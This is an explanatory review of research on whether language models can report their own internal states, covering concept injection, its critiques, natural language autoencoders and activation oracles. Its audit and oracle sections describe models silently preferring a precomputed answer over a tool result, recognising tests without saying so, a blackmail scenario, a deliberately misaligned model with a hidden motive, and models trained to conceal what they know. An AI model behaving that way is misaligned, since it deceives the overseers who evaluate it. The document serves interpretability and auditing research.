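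They first had to create preferences that the models could not have read about. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, for instance floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and +100. The character always preferred the option with the higher total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

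where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, scaled so that attributes are comparable. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character and never showed them the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models actually used. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state those weights. The models could not look back at their choices, and because the weights were random, common sense would not help them guess.

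| Correlation between stated weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about preferences the models already had. For 100 characters the models had learned nothing about in the experiment, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

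So a model can sometimes describe a tendency it learned only from examples. This need not involve introspection, since learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them, without any access to how they choose.

These correlations are too low for auditing hiring decisions. Weights spread evenly between −100 and +100 have a standard deviation of 58. If the weights in use are spread about as widely, even at a correlation of 0.75 the best estimate from a model's report would typically be off by $58\sqrt{1 - 0.75^2}$, or about 38 points. That is accurate enough to tell whether ceiling height matters a great deal to Macbeth, but a bias that changes interview rates by a few percentage points probably corresponds to a much smaller weight, too small to detect with an error of that size.

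A model's reports about its own decisions may also be less accurate for race and gender than for ceiling height. Developers train chatbots to avoid discrimination, and this training could teach a model to deny using race whether or not it does. Plunkett and colleagues did not test protected attributes, but researchers could use their design to do so. They could train a known preference for one gender into a model, ask the model about it, and see whether the answers reflect the size of the preference. They would still need matched résumés to show that such reports are also accurate for a bias nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

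## Asking models to report changes made to their activations

Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' self-reports because they could measure the weights the models used. Few self-reports can be checked this way. When a model says it hesitated over an answer, the remark may come from something in its activations, or it may repeat what people tend to write about hard questions. Comparing the remark with a probe's output doesn't help much, because the probe may be wrong too. The researcher needs to know something about the activations without relying on the remark or the probe, and the surest way is to insert it themselves.

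In concept injection, the researcher does this by adding the vector for a known concept, such as bread, before asking whether the model notices an injected thought. In control trials, the researcher asks the same question without adding a vector. The text is identical, so if the model's answers differ systematically, the difference must come from the activations.

### Privileged access

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outsider could not get from the input. They fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether it would choose the more profitable option when asked about charging customers for software updates. They fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On unfamiliar datasets, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that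 it used information missing from the training facts.

The advantage was limited. According to *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a summary of the work, models struggled to predict their behaviour on long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that a model might predict its answer by working it out, which does not require inspecting its internal states.

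Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about an internal state than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and found that the models could appear to introspect on it while failing this standard. For example, a model might infer a high temperature from its own rambling text, but another reader could infer the same from that text.

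Results are mixed for models without special training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports no evidence of introspection in tests on 21 open models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in certain ways), but that this ability does not transfer easily between tasks.

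An outsider who reads only the prompt cannot tell an injection trial from a control trial. Singh and colleagues therefore accept that the basic injection experiment meets the condition of privileged access, but they dispute how much that establishes.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Most later studies adapt the procedure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models in four steps:

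1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activation at the last token before the answer. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result is the vector for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
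3. On injection trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
4. Have another model grade the answer. A success must be coherent, claim detection, name the right concept, and claim detection before it mentions the concept.

The rule about order matters because steering alone can make a model talk about bread. If the model writes two sentences about bread and then says it seems to be thinking about bread, it could have inferred this from its own text. Lindsey calls the requirement that rules this out internality. The report must also be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes.

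Lindsey's remaining criterion is metacognitive representation. The model must register that it is in a certain state before or while reporting it. Suppose a researcher strengthens the activations for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may start with "I am thinking about" and continue with "love" only because that has become the most probable next word. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing. It is less likely to explain a correct answer when the researcher asks whether anything was injected, because the vector for "love" has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey concedes that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

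Lindsey tried injecting concepts at many layers and several strengths. With the best combination, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials. None of the production models claimed an injection in 100 control trials. A model with a true false-positive rate of 3% would make no errors in 100 trials only about 5% of the time, so occasional lucky guesses can't explain the 20%. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised false alarms, as did base models, which have had no chatbot training. No base model named injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms.

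Opus 4.1 succeeded most often when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the network, at strengths of 2 and 4. At lower strengths, the model usually denied noticing anything. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the output, and with the vector for "dust" the model began to describe a speck of dust. At the highest strengths, the text was garbled. In one of the stranger failures, with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean was calm.

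Strengths are hard to compare across layers. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that raw concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so the same multiplier makes a much bigger change at the later layer. Some later studies avoid this problem by setting the strength relative to the size of the original activation.

Lindsey also varied the vector and the question. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". To test whether the model claimed detection only because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of trials. But when the prompt did not explain the experiment and just asked whether the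 model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

One experiment tested whether models use information about their activations even when they aren't asked about injected thoughts. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as its own. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. This effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one where detection of injected thoughts worked best, so the two probably rely on different mechanisms.

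### How one model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the computation behind these reports. Lindsey was one of the project's advisers. The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts into the model, usually at layer 37 of 62. They used transcoders, networks that break part of a layer's computation into features, much as a sparse autoencoder breaks down activations.

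They found two groups of features that affect the model's answer. Gates, which lie mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything and become less active as the injection gets stronger. The hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers lie mostly in the layers just after the injection, and each responds to changes along its own direction. Together they suppress the gates, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model stops giving its default "No".

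To test this account, the researchers reset the top gates during injection trials to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, although no small group of carriers had much effect on detection.

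Naming the concept depends on other parts of the network. When the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model often completed the sentence with the right concept. Resetting the gates reduced its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

The ability to detect injections comes from training after the base model. Gemma's base version claimed an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about as often on injection trials, so it couldn't tell the two apart. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B publish versions from several stages of training, and the first that could tell them apart came after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability. The researchers don't know why the comparison matters.

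Post-training may also hide the detection ability it creates, since chatbots learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues erased the refusal direction, along which activations vary when a model declines a request. At an injection strength of 2, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 11 to 56 percentage points, so the edited model was much better at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one, as well as more willing to report an injection. But it both detected the injection and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of injection trials, up from 4.6%, so it still failed to name the concept in most of the trials where it detected one.

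In another experiment, the researchers trained a single constant vector on 400 concepts and added it to the activations in every trial. On 100 other concepts, the detection rate rose by 75 percentage points with no false positives. Because the vector is the same whether or not a concept is injected, it provides no information about which trials contain an injection. That information must already have been in the activations, and the vector made the model more likely to report it.

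### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar hidden ability in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model about the injection. They fixed the words of that exchange in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from its own text. The vector was gone by the time the model answered, so it could affect the answer only through stored results from the first exchange.

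With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how a transformer can reach its earlier states, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised these probabilities to 0.8% and 39.9%, respectively. Filler text of the same length and an upbeat text about gardening had little effect in this setting.

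Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the signal arises. This method converts an activation from a middle layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The difference between injection and control trials appeared around layer 48 and peaked near layer 60, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injection trials. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Macar and colleagues' gates might explain this drop, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested this.

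It is hard to say how large this ability is because the results depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers asked Qwen only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", its accuracy was between 68% and 84% (chance is 50%), and it did best with the filler text. It did about as well when they falsely told it that they had changed its weights as when they correctly described the injection. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Macar and colleagues found more consistent results across prompts in Gemma and Qwen3-235B.

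### A drift towards "yes"

Injecting a vector might simply make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. However, a count of answers can miss a drift. A logit is the score a model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities. If the model can answer only yes or no, then

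$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no})$$

Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 4 on every question. If a question about injected thoughts starts at $d = -2$, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 88%. If a question about whether the Earth is flat starts at $d = -10$, the probability rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and a researcher counting answers would see no change.

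Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, compared logits in Llama 3.1 8B and found this drift. After they allowed for the model's initial preference for "no", apparent detection accuracy was 97.3% for strong injections at the first layer. But the injection raised $d$ by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) likewise concludes that yes-or-no detection is confounded in small models.

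*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post, extends the comparison to 14 open models. On average, injection shifted answers to the two kinds of question equally, though individual models showed large differences in both directions. The post proposes that injection makes models less certain of any answer, which pulls $d$ towards zero and would look like a drift towards "yes" on questions where the model starts with a firm "no". Consistent with this, several models became less sure that the Earth is round. The post also reports that models asked about an injected thought of oceans were no more likely to say yes when the injected concept was oceans than when it was unrelated, such as masquerades.

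These results are serious for small models, but they don't explain everything in larger ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used the logit lens on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the models were asked about injected thoughts, injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even in trials where the model went on to say no. On ordinary questions whose answer is no, injection lowered the ratio.

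Macar and colleagues also argue against a single direction that promotes "yes". If there were one, adding the difference between two concepts might trigger detection, but subtracting it could not. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both worked in 23.3% of cases, which rules out a simple "yes" direction. A general loss of certainty could also make both work, but that alone would lead the model to say yes about half the time at most, and Gemma detected one concept, trees, in 97% of trials.

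Researchers can also avoid yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one it was. The model's yes-or-no answers had been uninformative, but here it was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked which of two sentences had the stronger injection, it was right up to 83% of the time. It could do both tasks only when the vectors were injected in early layers. A vector added that early is similar to a strange word in the input, so the model may have been spotting the odd sentence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives evidence against this explanation. In a similar task with ten candidate tokens, models were poor at locating the concept words when researchers wrote them into the text instead of injecting vectors.

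### Noticing a change without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts, many more than Lindsey had used, and examined the models' wrong guesses. If a model could identify the injected concept, even roughly, its wrong guesses should be related to it. For example, it might guess "water" when the concept was oceans. Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

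| Model and condition | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none | Reports it and names it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| The same, without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 0% | 12.9% |

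*For Lederman and Mahowald, each figure on injection trials is from the layer with the highest rate, and incoherent answers are left out.*

Their other experiments separate the two abilities further. In one, they put the injected word in the conversation before the question, as if the model had written it. This improved Qwen's naming of the concept more than its detection of the injection, and it caused no false alarms. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but for injections at later layers, the model mentioned the concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. "Apple" typically appeared after about 12 words, and the correct name after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. The continuing injection seems to push the model towards the concept's name until the model writes it.

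They conclude that the models do detect that something is unusual, but then make up what it is. They compare this to an account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people invent explanations for their own behaviour after the fact.

Even the detection is less specific than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, and at many layers it said yes as often as when asked about itself. They attributed this to a bias produced by the prompt and focused on layers where Qwen said yes about the other model less often. At one of those layers, under strong injection, Qwen still reported in 29% of its coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They think some real detection remains because Qwen reported an injected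 thought of its own more often than it made either of these claims.

A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues seems to contradict this picture. After removing the injected vector, they gave Qwen-32B a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. For the best prompt, the choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 = 3.17$. The model identified "programming" almost perfectly but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of the injection persist. If the stored activations are still shifted towards programming, the model is more likely to choose that item whether or not it recognises that someone injected the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point and add that information about the concept was highest under a prompt where the model detected injections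 no better than chance.

### Altered activations and altered prompts

A model might respond to an injection as it would to any other irregularity. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a condition in which they manipulated the text instead of the activations. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

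The researchers first gave the models only two options, an injected thought or no intervention. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected injections and raised few false alarms on ordinary prompts, as Claude had. But they also labelled many manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. This is weak evidence on its own, because the models had no way to say that someone had tampered with the text. The researchers therefore added a third option, an intervention in the prompt.

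No model could reliably tell the two interventions apart. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought. Gemma mostly said that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B reported almost no interventions when given two options and slightly more when given three, but it didn't tell them apart. Success with two options is therefore no evidence that a model can tell a change to its activations from a strange prompt. If a model mostly picks one option, these results don't prove that its activations lack the relevant information, because it may be failing to handle the question.

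The researchers also make the more basic objection that everything a language model does depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive is using its own representation of the review's sentiment, yet nobody calls this introspection. The researchers would reserve the word for a second-order process, in which one computation takes a representation of another computation as its input. On this view, behaviour alone can't establish introspection, and experimenters would also need to find the second-order process inside the network. The researchers make a similar case against experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations.

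In defence of the positive results, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they claim only that models can report some interventions, which doesn't require second-order monitoring. They leave open whether the signal they found in the middle layers would distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt. Macar and colleagues argue that Gemma's reports depend on its internal states through a computation with several stages, and so are more than a shallow artefact. Singh and colleagues call that work an important first step, but point out that a circuit for detecting anomalies fits their own explanation equally well.

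Lindsey had also tested whether models confuse injected thoughts with text. The models read a sentence while Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word at the same tokens. They could name the word when asked what they were thinking about, and could still copy the sentence when asked. All the Claude models did better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. These results make it unlikely that an injection simply causes the model to misread its input. But Lindsey told the models in each question whether to report a thought or a text, whereas Singh and colleagues' models had to work out the source themselves.

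### Models that outsiders cannot test

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Lindsey's experiments on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, because customers have no access to the models' activations. Singh and colleagues note that this prevented them from running the three-way test on the models Lindsey used. Outsiders also lack access to the activations of OpenAI's and Google's closed models. Even if the critics are right about every open model they tested, they may be wrong about Claude.

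Shiller tried to narrow this gap by repeating the existing experiments on a wide range of models for Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. His review, published in December 2026, also examines how far a model's image of itself as an AI leads it to deny having mental states, and tests explanations that don't involve introspection. He argues that nobody should assume current training is likely to produce introspection, and that the other explanations generally undermine the case for it. He does not rule out introspection in the closed models, but since open models show similar behaviour for other reasons, he thinks it is now up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

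Anthropic could do much of this without releasing any weights, by running the three-way test on its own models and publishing their wrong guesses, the logits on control questions, and the answers when the question is about another model. If a Claude model passed these tests, that would be strong evidence that the ability goes beyond detecting anomalies, while a model that failed would look much like the open ones.

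### From planted concepts to bias and confidence

An auditor who wants to know whether gender influenced a hiring decision has a harder problem than any in these experiments. An injection is strong and out of place, whereas a woman's name on a résumé produces a representation of gender that is normal in size and fits the text. In Gemma, the gates keep the answer at "No" until a disturbance is large enough to suppress them. Such a circuit would presumably not react to an ordinary representation of gender, even if that representation changed the decision.

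The same is true of confidence. Models are often unsure, so being unsure of a drug recommendation is not an anomalous state. Models can state a confidence that partly tracks their accuracy, but in Gemma the stated confidence seems to come from assessing the finished answer, and there is no evidence that it uses the circuit that detects injections. A model's success at reporting injections is therefore little reason to trust its stated confidence, and vice versa.

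Even if a model reports that something unusual happened, it might not be able to identify the cause. For an auditor, such a report is much less useful than one that names gender as the cause. A model that outputs "apple" when the injected concept was oceans could also name the wrong cause of a biased decision.

The error rates create another difficulty. Suppose Gemma detected natural influences as well as it detects injections at strength 2, and that half of an employer's decisions involved such an influence. Every "yes" would be right, but 89% of the influences would go unreported, so a "no" would lower the probability of an influence only from 50% to 47%. Erasing the refusal direction would catch more of them at the price of false alarms. If only 1 decision in 100 involved an influence, the chance that a "yes" was right would be

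$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.638}{0.01 \times 0.638 + 0.99 \times 0.073} = 0.08$$

A model's ability to report changes to its activations is closer to being useful, or troublesome, when someone makes those changes deliberately. Macar and colleagues cite work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who fine-tuned a model to detect 95.5% of injections without false positives. Such a model might warn of tampering. But researchers also steer models for legitimate reasons, such as to stop a model from behaving differently when it suspects a test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against assuming that a model won't detect the steering.

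An experiment more relevant to bias would use changes similar in size to those that occur naturally. Researchers could give the model a résumé with a man's name and move the model's activations along the gender direction to the average position for women's résumés. They could then ask the model whether gender had affected its decision. They would know the size of the change and could measure whether it altered the decision, so they could check the model's report against both.

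## Models trained to translate activations into words

The models in the injection experiments weren't trained to report their activations, and many of their answers were a default "No" or "apple". To build a translator for this task, researchers copy the model they want to study, called the target model, and train the copy to take an activation as input and write about it. The target model doesn't change, and the translator can reveal something that the target model has learned to deny.

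A translator can mention an attribute without being trained on labelled examples of it, which a probe would need. The two main designs are the natural language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation, and the activation oracle, which answers a question about it.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic released the method in May 2026, with the details in a paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Training repeats four steps:

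1. Run the target model on a text and record the activation at one token, usually in a middle or late layer. Scale it to length one.
2. Give the activation to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model. The activation takes the place of one token in a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs.
3. Give only those paragraphs to the reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It outputs a vector.
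4. Measure the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small distances.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the rebuilt activation, the two copies are trying to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

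measures their success. FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers warm-start it first. They show Claude Opus 4.5 a text, ask what a language model reading it must be "thinking about", and train the verbaliser to produce similar summaries from the activation alone. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser close to ordinary language.

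The objective doesn't require the description to be true. If the verbaliser produced "a letter about gardening" for every résumé with a woman's name and "a recipe for soup" for every résumé with a man's, and the reconstructor learned this code, both copies would be rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the autoencoders don't seem to rely on secret patterns in the wording.

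A description can help the reconstructor even when what it says is false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained an autoencoder on a small Qwen model, using false summaries from Claude for the warm start. The finished autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that token reached 0.67.

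Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation faithfully. A shelf mark, similarly, identifies a library book without describing its contents. Early results by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, are consistent with this argument. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

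### What the descriptions recover

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what an activation would contain. The descriptions recovered traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. Scores improved over training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model that read the whole text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these results don't show that they require activations.

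Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made that comparison in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. After removing texts that gave the answer away, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the age group of a blog's author, the native language of an essay's writer and the period in which a book was written. Qwen guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. Its activations therefore contain information about authors that it doesn't state when asked. Given only the text, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen, so an auditor with access to a strong model might learn more by asking it to read the applications.

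### Use in audits before release

Anthropic used the method when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. These results led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

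In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and found that the precomputed answer had more influence than the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

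Anthropic researchers also used the descriptions to estimate how often Claude represents a situation as a test without saying so. They reported signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspects a test, so they checked whether the estimate changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away, and stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic.

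These checks support comparisons between settings, but the 26% rate can't be read as a probability. The researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 sampled tokens showed signs of suspicion, and a different number of tokens would have given a different rate. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did.

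Anthropic also tested whether an automated auditor could find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools. Anthropic has since used autoencoders in its work on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

### False statements in the descriptions

When researchers checked the Opus 4.6 descriptions against the text, claims about the general theme were right 64% of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28%, and claims about specific details 24%. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The small Qwen autoencoder was much worse. Even with a normal warm start, its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to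 7.6% during the main training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim is true. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The second sign is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to isolated details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so longer training of the same kind is unlikely to eliminate them.

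Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, with Claude as the judge. When they applied them throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague. Applying them only in a short final phase made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail. But the judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so the training neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state. It therefore gives no direct reason to trust those claims more, though a bias audit would depend on them.

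### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. An oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation from the target model at each placeholder:

$$r' = r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

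Here $r$ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and $h$ is the target model's activation. Rescaling $h$ to the length of $r$ keeps the input within a range the oracle can handle. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after the recorded activations.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models that had learned to conceal information. Some of these models answered as if the user were always a man, or always a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. Oracles identified the assumed gender almost every time. Other models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

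An oracle can also give the right answer without reading the state it is asked about. An activation near the end of a résumé carries traces of the preceding words. If the oracle recovers the name Tamika from them, it can infer the applicant's gender even if the target model did not. Researchers call this text inversion. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. On questions such as the person's favourite food, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So oracles can read some information that is not in the text, but they missed most of these facts.

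An oracle can also answer from general knowledge. If an auditor asks whether an applicant for a nursing job is a woman, the oracle can answer yes because most nurses are women. The auditor might then attribute the oracle's stereotype to the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained their own oracles. When asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also shift scores by 10%. The researchers give more weight to unprompted descriptions because a question can suggest an answer.

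An auditor could ask the oracle the same question about activations from a different applicant. If the answer stayed the same for men and women, it probably came from the question. This test wouldn't rule out text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the résumé's text from the activations. To check for that, the auditor would need to compare the oracle with a model that reads only the résumé.

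### How far an oracle's confidence can be trusted

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer when they are likely to be wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested five ways to measure an oracle's confidence. They used the secret-word task because neither the text nor general knowledge reveals the word. There were 20 possible words, four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and 6,000 trials for each method and oracle.

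| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the answer when the oracle must choose among the 20 words | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

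*Lowest and highest of four oracles; sampled answers at the default temperature of 1.0.*

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" on nearly every trial, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. In one case, an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement among its samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The oracles therefore have usable information about their own reliability that their stated confidence doesn't reflect, much as Miao and Ungar found for ordinary chatbots.

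Giving the oracle a list of possible answers was the most effective change, raising accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. When answering in free text, the oracles often wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word. With the list, at least 90% of the answers in each oracle's most confident half were correct.

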